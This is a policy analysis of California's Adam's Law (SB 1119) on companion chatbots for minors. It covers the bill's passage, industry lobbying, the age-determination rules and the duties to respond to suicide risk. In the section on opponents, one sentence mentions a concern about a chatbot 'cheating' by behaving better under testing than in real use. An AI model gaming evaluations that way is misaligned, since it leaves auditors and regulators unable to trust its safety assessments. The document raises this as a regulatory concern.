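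The merged measure would have required companies to distinguish children from adults, assess risks every year, submit to independent audits and give parents controls, including alerts if a child showed signs of self-harm. It would also have banned advertising aimed at children and stopped chatbots from fostering emotional dependence. The Attorney General would have enforced it through investigations and financial penalties. The announcement did not mention a right for families to sue.

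Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, explained the alliance by telling KQED that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that trust mattered for the "societal license to be able to operate". Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, explained it by pointing to polls showing strong support for protections and saying he would use whichever route worked.

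Padilla was less keen. He wanted the Legislature to handle the issue in public, and he objected to a plan to write the measure into the state constitution because later legislators would find it very hard to revise. That is a serious drawback because the technology changes within months.

Other children's advocates criticized the measure. In March 2026 a coalition published an open letter against "OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California", and the advocacy group Children Now said the measure had "numerous loopholes". By August OpenAI and Common Sense Media had paused the campaign but kept their ballot committee open.

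Much of the measure survived in SB 1119 and AB 2023. Assembly staff wrote that the two bills sought to build on the measure's framework, and the bills cover the same main subjects: age, risk assessments, content, privacy, audits and enforcement. Senate Judiciary Committee staff traced the bills to meetings with interested groups after the veto, which is compatible with that account. OpenAI had therefore endorsed a good part of the plan months before it endorsed the bill. The largest addition was a right for harmed children and their parents to sue.

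### Nine votes and hardly any opposition

CalMatters (2026) publishes the successive drafts of SB 1119 with the committees' analyses and votes. The Assembly's final vote count comes from the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*, a press release by the bill's three authors.

| Date in 2026 | Where | Bill | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Senate privacy committee | SB 1119 | 7–0 |
| 21 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | SB 1119 | 13–0 |
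| April | Assembly privacy committee | AB 2023 | 13–2 |
| 14 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | SB 1119 | 6–0 |
| Between 14 May and 16 June | Full Senate | SB 1119 | 39–0 |
| June | Assembly Judiciary Committee | SB 1119 | 10–1 |
| July | Assembly privacy committee | SB 1119 | 12–2 |
| August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | SB 1119 | 11–1 |
| 31 August | Full Assembly | SB 1119 | 64–4 |

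These totals leave out members who did not vote, and in Sacramento not voting can be a quiet way to withhold support. Senators Jones and Seyarto, for example, recorded no vote in the privacy committee but voted yes on the Senate floor. No vote was recorded for 12 of the Assembly's 80 seats on the last night. Even if all 12 had voted no, the bill would have passed four to one.

AB 2023, by Wicks and Bauer-Kahan, had reached the Senate by June and then became redundant. The two joined Padilla in authoring SB 1119, which the Legislature sent to Newsom.

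### Who wanted it weaker, and who wanted it stronger

When Maria Raine testified in April, the committee listed eight organisations against SB 1119 and five for it. The five supporters were Children Now, Mothers Against Media Addiction, Encode AI, the Transparency Coalition and the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy. Seven of the eight opponents were business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the American Innovators Network, which represents startups.

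The eighth opponent, the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego's law school, thought the bill was too weak. It wanted a ban on emotionally manipulating children into coming back to a chatbot, and it objected that the bill protected children only from severe psychological harm. It also called "the AI cheating" the greatest threat to risk assessments, presumably meaning a chatbot that behaves better in a test than in use.

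By June, the institute had moved to "support if amended," along with a parents' group, Parent Collective. They wanted the bill to adopt stronger enforcement provisions from a New York bill that had borrowed from AB 1064. The number of outright supporters had doubled to ten and now included Common Sense Media, the Los Angeles school district and the California Catholic Conference. Consumer Attorneys of California also offered to support the bill if it was amended.

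The institute got part of what it wanted. The final law restricts several kinds of emotional manipulation, including encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, but the word "severe" stayed in the definition of psychological harm.

Most of the business groups settled on "oppose unless amended", a position that invites negotiation. In April, a coalition that included the Chamber had praised the bill's general approach because it let young people keep using AI and relied on an existing age-checking law, AB 1043. Newsom had signed AB 1043 and SB 243 as part of the same child-safety package, announced in the Office of Governor Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children* (2025).

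The coalition complained early on that some duties seemed to cover adults, that the definitions of harm were loose, and that private advocacy groups might see confidential audit reports. Committee staff suggested amendments on all three points before the hearing on 20 April, so business groups were changing the bill well before OpenAI took a public position on it.

More broadly, they argued that California should wait. TechNet wrote that SB 243 had only just taken effect and that nobody yet knew whether it worked. That is a reasonable point about evidence, but operators don't have to file their first reports under SB 243 until July 2027, so waiting for them would probably have delayed a new law until 2028.

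TechNet also objected to limits of one hour per session and two hours per day, which it thought might suit some products but not a general assistant that a 17-year-old uses for school. That objection is fair for a student with a long assignment, but an exemption for general assistants would have covered the one Adam Raine used.

The American Innovators Network argued that large platforms could afford audits but most startups could not, because few people are qualified to audit AI systems and they charge a great deal. The final law exempts operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue from audits until 2032, which gave the startups most of what they had asked for on that point.

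### The last week of August

Lawmakers rewrote SB 1119 twice in August, after the Assembly Appropriations Committee analysed the June draft. The first rewrite removed a yearly public report by the Attorney General, which the Senate's fiscal staff had listed as a major cost. It also deleted the special duties that SB 243 gave operators toward users they knew were minors. TechNet had complained that operators would face two overlapping sets of rules, and Assembly staff had suggested that Padilla align them.

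The second rewrite came on Friday, 28 August. It narrowed the cases in which families can sue, dropped a general duty to keep chatbots from posing an unreasonable risk to children, and reduced what auditors automatically send the Attorney General. California's constitution requires the final text of a bill to be public for 72 hours before the vote, so Friday was in practice the last day to change a bill due for a vote on Monday night.

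OpenAI was not on any of the lists of supporters and opponents that staff compiled from April to July. This does not show that it was neutral, because a company can leave public opposition to others. On the Friday of the final rewrite, OpenAI (2026) sent Newsom a letter of strong support, signed by Ann O'Leary, its vice president for global policy.

O'Leary listed the provisions that OpenAI supported, including age checks, independent audits, parental controls and limits on targeted advertising, but left out the right to sue. She defended memory at some length, calling it "integral to this safe, age-appropriate experience" because it helps ChatGPT recognise worrying patterns, and she welcomed the bill's authors' efforts to preserve responsible uses of it. The final law switches memory off by default but makes exceptions, including one for information needed to keep a child safe. O'Leary also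 expected the work of carrying out the law to bring "opportunities to improve key provisions", which suggests that OpenAI will ask for more changes.

She wrote in her letter that, in a given week, nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity. The figure supports keeping access for teenagers, but it is not evidence that they seldom use ChatGPT for company, because it would include teenagers who use it for both.

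OpenAI had commercial reasons to support the bill by then. On 18 August it had launched ChatGPT for Teens, which places users it believes to be under 18 in a version with stronger protections, break reminders and parental controls. The product already had, or nearly had, much of what SB 1119 would require, while smaller rivals might have to build it from scratch. OpenAI may also have sincerely wanted the rules, and the letter doesn't show how much each motive counted.

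That week Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to speak with Newsom about the bill, Politico reported. According to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids’ AI Chatbot Safety*, a person familiar with the matter denied that the two spoke directly that week. OpenAI would not comment on the record about Altman's attempt, but told Politico that Newsom had talked to many interested parties.

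The report and the denial can both be true, since Altman may have tried and failed. The denial also doesn't rule out contact between their staffs. Gizmodo found it unclear whether he had any part in the amendments, and the timing alone is weak evidence that he did. Trade groups had been asking for months for narrower lawsuits and lighter audits. Newsom had also already vetoed one chatbot bill, so the authors had a strong reason to avoid a second veto. Wicks said they had negotiated for months and "held the line on the essential safeguards".

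The record does show that OpenAI fought AB 1064 in 2025, backed a measure in January 2026 that had no announced right for families to sue, and publicly endorsed SB 1119 on the day its authors narrowed families' right to sue. That endorsement came too late to affect any committee vote, but it made a veto less likely.

Newsom had until 30 September to decide on the bill, according to California Courts' *California passes bills relating to child use of social media platforms, chatbots* (2026). He signed it on 10 September. Lecher reported that the chatbot law drew less controversy than another of the 13 bills he signed that day, which bars social media companies from offering "addictive" features to users under 16.

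### What Maria Raine's testimony changed

Most of SB 1119 was written before Raine testified. The draft of 25 March already contained the crisis protocol, time limits, parental controls, audits and right to sue. In their analysis for her hearing, staff had also proposed a shorter deadline for warning parents, so that change cannot have been a response to her testimony there.

SB 1119 did not need Raine's testimony to win votes. No committee cast more than two votes against it, and the Legislature had passed a stricter bill, AB 1064, in 2025, before she testified on SB 1119. The main obstacle that year was the governor, who vetoed AB 1064.

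Her son's case played a larger part than her testimony. Committee staff described it in their analyses before she testified, and the bill's authors named the law after him and credited families' advocacy when it passed. The Raines had been campaigning since 2025, and her testimony in April was a small part of that campaign. If they changed the outcome, they most likely did so by making it harder for Newsom to issue a second veto, because this bill carried their dead son's name and had their public support.

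Under the April draft's 48-hour deletion rule, OpenAI would by default have erased nearly all the chats from which the Raines learned what had happened to Adam. The final law instead requires operators to keep certain records for at least three years after a serious incident. No public statement shows that the Raines asked for this change, but their case illustrates the reason for it.

The bill became weaker on the point Raine had pressed hardest. She had told legislators that nobody was notified. The April draft set operators a deadline for warning a linked parent. Under the final law, an operator that finds an imminent threat can choose between warning the parent and connecting the child directly to a crisis line. Raine and her husband still welcomed the law's passage as "a serious and much needed step forward".

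### Six months with fewer duties to children

The deletion of SB 243's duties toward known minors leaves a gap before the duties that replace them begin on 1 July 2027. The deletion has no start date of its own, and an ordinary California law signed in September takes effect on the following 1 January. A court would have little basis for assuming that the Legislature meant to delay the deletion too, because the drafters wrote the July date into the new sections but not into the deletion.

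From 1 January to 30 June 2027, neither law will require operators to remind a known minor to take a break, or to tell every known minor that the chatbot is an AI. The specific duty to take measures against sexually explicit material for minors will also lapse, as will the right to claim at least $1,000 for a violation.

The gap does not affect the rules most relevant to Adam's death. Adam's Law keeps SB 243's suicide protocol, which covers users of every age. Operators must still tell anyone who could reasonably mistake a chatbot for a human that it is not one, and warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. Other laws on obscenity and dangerous products also continue to apply.

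OpenAI already gives teenagers break reminders and stronger protection from sexual content, and it has little reason to remove them during the six-month gap. The risk is greater with smaller companion services that added such features only because SB 243 required them. The Legislature could close the gap early in 2027 with an urgency bill, which would take effect immediately. Such a bill needs a two-thirds vote in each house, and SB 1119 passed with more than that.

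## Which chatbots are covered, and how a user's age is determined

The protections in Adam's Law apply only when a companion chatbot is talking with a child, so an operator has to know whether its product fits the legal definition and whether each user is under 18. Operators are likely to make more mistakes about age than about the definition, because the definition is broad and they cannot see who is typing.

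### The definition and its exemptions

Adam's Law takes its definition of a companion chatbot from SB 243. The chatbot must have "a natural language interface", meaning that people talk to it in ordinary sentences, and give "adaptive, human-like responses". These requirements exclude phone menus and programs that pick from canned replies, but almost any chatbot built on a large language model meets them.

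Whether a chatbot is covered usually depends on whether it is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", regardless of what its maker intended. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment*, a survey of 2026 bills, treats California's wording as the model for definitions based on capability. Some other bills base their definitions on whether a company markets its chatbot as a companion.

The definition also mentions "anthropomorphic features", such as a human-sounding personality, and the ability to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". Both follow the word "including", so it is unclear whether a chatbot must have them or whether they are only examples. An operator could argue that a chatbot with no memory cannot sustain a relationship. That argument is weak if the operator has only switched memory off, because Adam's Law requires operators to do so for children by default,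 and complying with the law is unlikely to exempt a chatbot from it.

SB 243 exempts a bot used only for customer service, business operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance. It also exempts a video game character that talks only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. A stand-alone smart speaker is exempt if it does not sustain a relationship with the user and is unlikely to provoke an emotional response.

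Adam's Law adds two exclusions, according to the enacted text published by CalMatters. A university or college is not an operator when it offers a chatbot exclusively for educational settings, nor is an organisation that offers one exclusively to its own personnel for work. Most of those users are adults, but a 17-year-old undergraduate or a teenager with a summer job would also lose the protections. High schools have no exclusion, so a school district that gave its pupils a general chatbot could count as an operator, as could the company that supplied it.

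Many companies build chatbots on a language model that they rent from someone else. In the state chatbot laws that Eichen compares in *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*, the duties fall on whoever makes the chatbot available to the public. California's definition of an operator works the same way, so a small company that builds a character on OpenAI's model must itself comply with Adam's Law for that character.

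### ChatGPT, a role-play app, an airline's bot and a tutor

ChatGPT fits the definition. The Assembly privacy committee's staff wrote in their July analysis that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini "can also be companion chatbots". TechNet complained the same month that the definition includes general-purpose systems. Because the committee's staff and the bill's critics read the definition the same way, a company will struggle to persuade a court that it means something narrower. OpenAI could cite the exemption for productivity, but that exemption doesn't cover a chatbot that people also confide in.

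A role-play app is the clearest case of a covered chatbot. The video game exemption would help its operator only if the characters did not discuss anything outside the game. Character.AI responded to lawsuits by announcing a ban on users under 18, and Adam's Law gives operators a reason to adopt one. An operator that admits no children must still determine users' ages, publish a description of how it does so, and answer to prosecutors if it breaks those rules, but the law's other duties would not apply. A child who got past the age check would be talking to a chatbot designed for adults, with little protection beyond SB 243's suicide protocol.

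An airline's bot that rebooks flights is exempt, but the exemption becomes doubtful if the airline wants customers to enjoy the bot's company. *A view from DC*, a commentary from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, discusses a Washington State law with very similar wording and warns that a company using a chatbot to build brand loyalty "may easily stray" into regulated territory. California's phrase "used only for" also leaves room for argument about whether the company's use counts or the customer's. If a lonely customer tells a bank's bot about a divorce and the bot replies with opening hours, it would be harsh to regulate the bank. The case for regulation is much stronger if the bot asks how the customer is coping and brings up the divorce again the next week.

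The homework tutor is the hardest of the four to classify, because there is no general exemption for education and the result depends on how the tutor is built. A tutor that discusses only the set textbook is probably not capable of meeting a user's social needs, and it might also qualify as a tool for analysing source information. A tutor that has a name and a warm manner, and remembers that a pupil had a bad week, is probably a companion chatbot, even if nearly all of its conversations are about algebra. Companies that don't want their tutors to be covered by the law therefore have a reason to make them narrower. That might protect children better than any later safeguard, but it would also make the tutors less useful.

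### Google and the drafting of other states' laws

In other states, companies have sought definitions that leave their main products out. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reported that the technology industry was heavily involved in many state chatbot bills. Some of the bills enacted in 2026 exempt most leading chatbots from the rules they appear to impose.

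In March, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All six closely resembled a new Oregon law, and all but Georgia's added an exemption for chatbots within another service. This exemption could benefit Google and Meta, which can put a chatbot inside products people already use, much more than companies whose chatbots are separate apps.

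Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing on 18 March. Neither Google nor the bills' sponsors answered Transformer's questions about its role in the wording. Koustubh Bagchi, of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had seen no model bill. He said Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when it worked with lawmakers on particular provisions. Working that way could produce near-identical exemptions in five states without a model bill, so his account does not really conflict with the accusation that Google shaped the laws.

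A law with a broad definition can still contain an exemption like this. Eichen says that Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have the broadest definitions, covering any public service that primarily simulates human conversation, whether or not it can act as a companion. Tech Policy Press' *What 12 State Companion Bot Laws Demand of AI Providers* puts Connecticut in the same group. Three of those states were on Transformer's list of bills with the exemption, although legislators may have changed the wording before enactment.

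California's definition has no exemption for a chatbot inside another service. If Meta's assistant can act as a companion, it is covered inside Instagram just as it would be in its own app. The definition comes from SB 243, which NPR notes consumer advocates regard as friendly to industry. SB 243 imposed mild duties but defined companion chatbots broadly, and Adam's Law now applies stricter duties under the same definition.

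A bill can also protect fewer children if its duties depend on what a company knows about a user's age. Under Hawaii's bill, some duties would have applied only if the company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition called such clauses a "technical loophole", because a company can have good reason to suspect that a user is a child without having been told. SB 243 had the same weakness, but Adam's Law requires operators to find out whether a user is a child.

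### Two ways to comply

Section 21811 of the law gives operators a choice. They can determine each user's age, or they can give every user the child protections.

An operator that determines age must start with the age signal created by AB 1043, the Digital Age Assurance Act. Newsom signed amendments to that act, AB 1856, on the same day as Adam's Law, and GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) has the full text. From 1 January 2027, whoever sets up an account on a new phone or computer must enter the main user's birth date or age. The operating system turns this into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. When someone downloads and opens an app, its developer must request the bracket from the operating system or the app store. The developer then legally has "actual knowledge" of the user's age range, even if it ignores the signal.

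This process does not prove a user's age. The act is written for a parent or another adult to set up the device, but it requires no evidence that one did, so a 14-year-old can enter a birth year of 1990. Developers must treat the signal as the main indicator of age unless they have "clear and convincing information" that it is wrong. A developer that tries in good faith to comply is not liable under AB 1043 for an incorrect signal.

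If an operator cannot determine a user's age from a signal, Adam's Law applies a fallback rule from SB 976, a 2024 law on addictive social media feeds. The test is whether the company has "reasonably determined that the user is not a minor", according to FindLaw's *California Code, Health and Safety Code*. The Attorney General must define what is reasonable, and the draft definition is in the California Department of Justice's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act Regulations*.

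Under the draft, a company could not rely on a user's own claim to be an adult, or on a payment method that minors can get. It could analyse a user's face, voice or behaviour, or accept a cryptographic proof that reveals only whether the person is a minor. It could accept a government identity document but could not require one. An inconclusive result would not count as proof of adulthood, and a user the company could not classify as an adult would have a right to appeal.

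Those rules may not be adopted by the law's deadline of 1 January 2027. In late November 2026, the California Department of Justice was still reviewing public comments, according to its *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026). Once the department finishes, a state office has up to 30 working days to review the result. A delay until spring should do little harm, since the protections that depend on a chatbot user's age don't begin until 1 July.

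The California Department of Justice's *Initial Statement of Reasons* says a company that receives an adult signal from a phone need not check further unless it has clear and convincing information to the contrary. This makes the two methods inconsistent, because a company can rely on a teenager's false birth date if it comes through the phone but not if the teenager types it into the app. The best defence of this difference is that a parent often sets up a young child's phone, before the child has any particular app in mind. That defence is much weaker for a 16-year-old who buys a used phone.

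An operator that does not want to check ages can treat everyone as a child. It must keep the default limits on time and memory for each user until it has actual knowledge that the person is an adult. Read literally, the section would prevent even a parent from relaxing those limits for a child on such a service, which the drafters almost certainly did not intend. A company whose adult customers work with its chatbot all day is unlikely to choose this option. It might suit a small tutoring service that has short sessions and does not want to collect data about its users.

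### A teenager's phone, a browser and an adult without a signal

Suppose a parent buys a phone in February 2027 for a 15-year-old and enters the correct birth date. When the teenager installs a chatbot and opens it, the operator requests an age signal and learns that the user is between 13 and 15. The operator must then apply the child protections, and it must keep using that age range when the teenager signs in on its website. The system was designed for this case and should work well here.

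For devices set up before 2027, the operating system's provider must offer a screen by 1 July where the account holder can enter an age, but the act does not require anyone to fill it in. Many families may dismiss the screen, and their teenagers' phones would then send no age bracket. A shared tablet registered to a parent sends an adult signal even when a child is using it.

An operator may still have better information about a user's age. Adam Raine's family alleges that ChatGPT had stored his. Under AB 1043 as amended, a stored age could override an adult signal if it amounted to clear and convincing information, and the operator could not wilfully disregard it. It is unsettled how much a chatbot user has to disclose to meet that standard. A single message from someone claiming to be 16 could be part of a short story, but months of messages about a driving test, a chemistry teacher and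 being grounded would be much stronger evidence that the user is a minor.

Suppose the 15-year-old opens the same chatbot in a web browser. If the teenager signs in to the account used in the phone app, the operator already has the age bracket. If the teenager makes a new account on a laptop, or the service needs no account, the website receives no signal. Earlier drafts of AB 1856, published by CalMatters (2026), would have sent signals to browser providers and website operators, but legislators removed that provision. The browser's developer would receive the bracket because a browser is an app, but could not simply pass it on, because AB 1043 forbids developers to share a signal with third parties for purposes the act does not require.

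The operator must then use the fallback. This is probably the easiest way around the law for a determined teenager, because it requires only a second account, not a forged document or a false birth date on the phone. The draft rules would require a company that has identified a child to treat that child consistently in its app and on its website, but the company can do this only if it recognises that the two accounts belong to the same person.

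An adult can lack a signal too. AB 1856 exempts anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets people copy, change and redistribute it. There may therefore never be an age bracket for a 45-year-old who uses the free system Linux, in which case the fallback applies. The exemption came after complaints from groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, which had called an earlier draft "an existential threat to open source developers" (EFF, 2026).

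The operator would have to reasonably determine this adult's age from her face, behaviour or other evidence. If the result were inconclusive, the draft rules would not let the operator class her as an adult, so in practice she would have a child's version of the chatbot until she appealed successfully. A service that treated everyone as a child would give her that version from the start, without checking her age.

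### Predicting age from behaviour

OpenAI uses age prediction to decide which ChatGPT users belong in its version for teenagers. The prediction comes from a classifier, which developers typically train on accounts whose owners' ages they know with some confidence. The classifier learns patterns that distinguish teenagers from adults, which might include the hours at which people write, the subjects they raise and their phrasing. As with scores for self-harm, the company then has to choose a cut-off for treating a user as a teenager.

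Age prediction suits chatbots better than most products because people tell chatbots so much about themselves. It needs no camera or document, can work in a browser, and can revise its estimate as evidence builds up. Someone like Adam, with months of messages about schoolwork, should be fairly easy to identify as a minor. Prediction works least well when there is little evidence, such as when a teenager opens a new account and asks a single desperate question.

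The draft rules for social media would allow companies to predict a user's age from behaviour if the method were reasonably effective, consistent and testable. They would also have companies publish figures for how well their methods identify minors. In the drafters' example, the share of minors who pass as adults is at most 2% at ages 14 and 15, 8% at 16 and 15% at 17. These figures are illustrative and do not come from a trial.

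At the drafters' example rates, a service with 1,000 users of each age from 14 to 17 would wrongly class as adults up to 20 of the 14-year-olds, 20 of the 15-year-olds, 80 of the 16-year-olds and 150 of the 17-year-olds. That is up to 270 of the 4,000, or nearly 7%. Of those 270, 230 would be 16 or 17, because users just under 18 differ so little from 18-year-olds. The drafters' percentages also leave out inconclusive results and users who refused to take part.

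An age classifier will wrongly flag some adults as children. If a service has a million users, 100,000 of them under 18, and its classifier catches 90% of the children and wrongly flags 5% of the adults, it would put 90,000 children and 45,000 adults in the teenagers' version. A third of the users there would be adults. A company that loses subscribers over this has a reason to raise the cut-off for flagging someone as a child, which would let more children through, and parents would not see the change.

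Adam's Law requires little disclosure about that choice. An operator that admits children must publish a high-level description of how it identifies them, but it does not have to provide an error rate. The draft rules would require social media companies to provide one. It is unclear whether that requirement would also apply to a chatbot company that adopts the fallback test, and the Attorney General could usefully clarify this in the final rules.

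A prediction may also contradict a phone's signal. The signal takes precedence, and a predicted 70% chance that a user is a child is hardly the clear and convincing information needed to override it. But nothing in Adam's Law stops an operator from giving a child's protections to a user whose phone reports an adult, and a company that takes its own predictions seriously should do so.

### What adults have to reveal

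EFF objects more broadly that age checks are easy to evade, create a risk of data breaches and force people to identify themselves before they speak, which may silence those who fear retaliation. EFF argued in its letter that millions of Californians would have to disclose "highly sensitive personal information" to reach lawful material. People challenging age checks in court also make this argument.

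The objection is much weaker against a signal than against an identity document. A driving licence shows a name, address, photograph and birth date, while a signal gives the app's developer only one of four age brackets. A birth date narrows people under 80 to those born on one of about 29,000 days, while "18 or over" describes most of the population. AB 1043 also requires operating systems to send only the minimum information needed.

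Privacy groups have taken different positions. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) praised the draft SB 976 rules as protecting both privacy and speech. It and EFF may disagree less than it seems, because EFF was attacking an earlier, broader version of the signal law, while EPIC was reviewing rules that bar companies from insisting on an identity document.

Bagchi, discussing Hawaii's bill, said that nobody can verify that a user is a minor "without being privacy invasive". California's signal avoids this problem only because it doesn't verify the user's age. Legislators could make the signal harder to fake by requiring proof of age when someone sets up a phone, but EFF's objection would then apply almost in full. Leaving the signal as it is protects adults' anonymity but misses some teenagers who lie. That seems the better choice as long as operators also have to act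 on what they learn from the conversations.

Every app that complies will learn a child's age bracket, such as under 13, and a dishonest developer could misuse that information even if the act forbids it. Most adults give up almost no privacy. The burden falls mainly on the minority without an age signal, who may have to show their face to a camera or have their conversations analysed.

SB 976 requires companies to delete information collected to determine age immediately after use, unless another law requires them to keep it. That should cover a photograph a user takes for an age check. The rule does much less when a company predicts age from a user's conversations, because the company collected those for another purpose.

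## What a chatbot must do when a child may be suicidal

From 1 July 2027, an operator that lets children use its companion chatbot must have a documented crisis response protocol. Section 21812(d)(1) of Adam's Law, whose enacted text is published by CalMatters, lists what the protocol must contain, and section 21812.5 adds duties that apply after a child has come to harm. Maria Raine complained that nobody told her about her son's plans. The law requires an operator to tell a parent in far fewer cases than some news reports have suggested.

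### Referral to a crisis service

The protocol's formal purpose is to reduce any material risk that the chatbot will produce statements promoting suicide or self-harm to a child, but most of the steps listed under it concern the child's state. The section requires every protocol to include the listed steps, whatever the chatbot has written, so an operator should not be able to avoid them by arguing that its chatbot never promotes suicide.

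One of these is timely support inside the chat, with a clear referral to a crisis service such as a suicide hotline or text line. The enacted text does not specify when the referral is due. A late-June version required it once the operator had determined that a child had expressed suicidal thoughts or self-harm, according to *SB 1119* (2026), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The omission probably matters little, because SB 243 still requires a referral whenever a user of any age expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

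TechNet complained that operators might need two protocols for the same situation, with nothing to establish which took precedence. The Legislature later removed other overlapping duties but kept both protocol requirements. An operator can probably satisfy both with a single document, since neither law forbids anything the other requires.

A referral is the least anyone would expect, but ChatGPT had already pointed Adam Raine towards help dozens of times, by either side's count.

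### A credible and imminent threat

The stronger duties begin only if the operator "determines there is a credible and imminent threat" that a child will engage in suicide or self-harm. The law does not define "credible" or "imminent." "Credible" presumably excludes song lyrics, jokes and fiction. "Imminent" is harder to apply, because the messages of a teenager who writes every week about wanting to die, but never mentions a time, might not meet that standard for months.

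Earlier drafts set a lower threshold for notifying parents. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of the April text, describes a duty to notify a linked parent within 12 hours after the child's account shows a substantial risk of a covered harm. Covered harms include financial loss and invasions of privacy, so the drafters had good reason to narrow that trigger. They could have done so by limiting the duty to suicide and self-harm. But they also required an imminent threat, which excludes the cases in which a parent would have the most time to act.

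The final text also changed when an operator's time to respond starts. Under the April text, it started when the account showed the risk, whether or not anyone at the company had noticed. Under the final text, the operator doesn't have to respond until it determines that a threat exists, so an operator with poor detection has fewer duties than one with good detection. The law sets no minimum for how many children in danger an operator must find. Operators must publish a description of their crisis protocol, and auditors will examine it, which should discourage companies from not looking for threats. But neither requirement would necessarily reveal that an operator has set its threshold for flagging a threat too high.

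### The choice between a parent and a crisis line

An operator that finds such a threat must take "at least one" of two actions. If the child's account is connected to a parent's, the operator can notify the parent as soon as practicable, and must then tell the child it is doing so. The operator cannot use this option if the notice would risk a threat of serious harm to the child. The other option is to give the child streamlined access to 988 or an equivalent helpline, or a way to connect to one directly through the child's device. Two lawyers, Eichen and Leong (2026), also read the provision as a choice in *Adam's Law*.

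Under the enacted text, an operator can comply by putting a direct connection to 988 on the child's screen, without telling a parent. Other accounts, however, describe parental notice as always required. Lecher wrote that if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, its operator "will be required to alert parents". A press release from the bill's authors, published by the California Senate, lists "provisions requiring notice to a parent" when there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm.

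The confusion is understandable, because earlier drafts did require notice and the clause on linked accounts still contains "shall". A prosecutor could argue that this makes notice compulsory whenever the accounts are linked. But that reading would leave "at least one" with no effect for those children, and courts generally avoid such readings.

In practice, every operator will need a way to connect children to a crisis line. It can't tell a parent when no parent has linked an account, and the law rules out telling a parent when that would endanger the child. Once an operator offers the crisis-line connection to every child, it has met its duty, and telling parents is voluntary.

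If this text had applied in April 2025, before parents could link accounts, OpenAI could have complied by offering Adam a direct connection to a crisis line. A button is better than a phone number in the middle of a reply because it takes less effort and connects the child to a person. But it is still a referral to a crisis line, and such referrals had not worked for Adam.

There are good reasons to require the crisis line every time. It offers a trained person within minutes, while a parent may be asleep, at work or the source of the trouble. A small operator may have no reliable way to check who a parent is. But these reasons do not explain why an operator is allowed to leave a linked parent uninformed when there is no sign of danger at home.

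If an operator chooses to tell a parent, "as soon as practicable" replaces the 12-hour limit, which could be stricter or looser. OpenAI has publicly committed to sending its alerts in less than an hour, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). A competitor that took a day would therefore have some trouble showing that it was impracticable to send an alert within an hour.

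### After serious self-harm or a death

Section 21812.5 applies when an operator has given notice of an imminent threat, or knows that a child user has died or seriously self-harmed. The operator must notify a parent as soon as practicable if it has not already done so. It must also preserve any conversation that indicates serious self-harm or a risk of it, in an exportable form, for at least three years. It may not delete the child's account while it holds those records.

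The law requires notice to a parent only at this point, after the harm has occurred. The duty extends beyond linked accounts, but it applies only "if practicable", which will excuse an operator that has no contact details for the family. Unlike the earlier notice, it has no exception for a child in danger at home. Read literally, it would require an operator that learned a child had survived a suicide attempt to tell a parent, even if the child had described that parent's violence. The operator could contact the other parent, if there is one. The Legislature should add the same exception to this duty.

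The section also requires that the operator know of the death or self-harm "based on the child user's conversations with the companion chatbot", which can be read in two ways. If the phrase describes how the operator found out, the duty would rarely arise after a death, because a child who has died cannot report it in the chat. If it describes what caused the harm, an operator that disputes the cause might say it knows of no such link and so has no duty. Ordinary court rules on preserving evidence would apply once a family sues, but the operator may have deleted the chats by then.

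Letting operators choose between notifying a parent and offering a crisis line creates another gap. An operator that has "provided notice" must keep the records. An operator that offered the crisis line instead has arguably not notified anyone, so it may not have to keep them unless it later learns of serious harm. A company that wants to hold fewer damaging records would then have a reason to choose the crisis line.

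### How a company detects a child at risk

The law leaves the method of detection to operators. No company can have people read every conversation that millions of teenagers have with its chatbot, so software screens them first. *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens* (Jackson, 2025) describes the process OpenAI introduced in September 2025. An automated system flags conversations that may indicate harm and sends them to specially trained staff. If the staff find signs of acute distress, they may notify the parents by email, text message or push notification, unless the parents have opted out.

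OpenAI later extended the idea to adults, who can nominate a friend or relative for the company to contact. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes the same combination of automated systems and trained reviewers.

A reviewer checks the classifier's score because the score alone is a poor reason to alarm a family. But review takes time, and it lets a stranger read some of the most private things a teenager has written. Review also creates uncertainty about when the operator must do more than give a referral. An operator might "determine" that a threat exists when the score crosses the cut-off, or only when a reviewer agrees. If a reviewer must agree, a child could wait in a queue for hours before the operator owed anything more.

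In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week, or about 1.2 million out of 800 million, had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning. The company also acknowledged that ChatGPT failed to direct people to professional help 9% of the time, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025).

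The 0.15% figure covers users of all ages, so the rate among teenagers could be higher or lower. It also counts only explicit signs, so it leaves out people who hint that they may be suicidal.

### False alarms among a million teenagers

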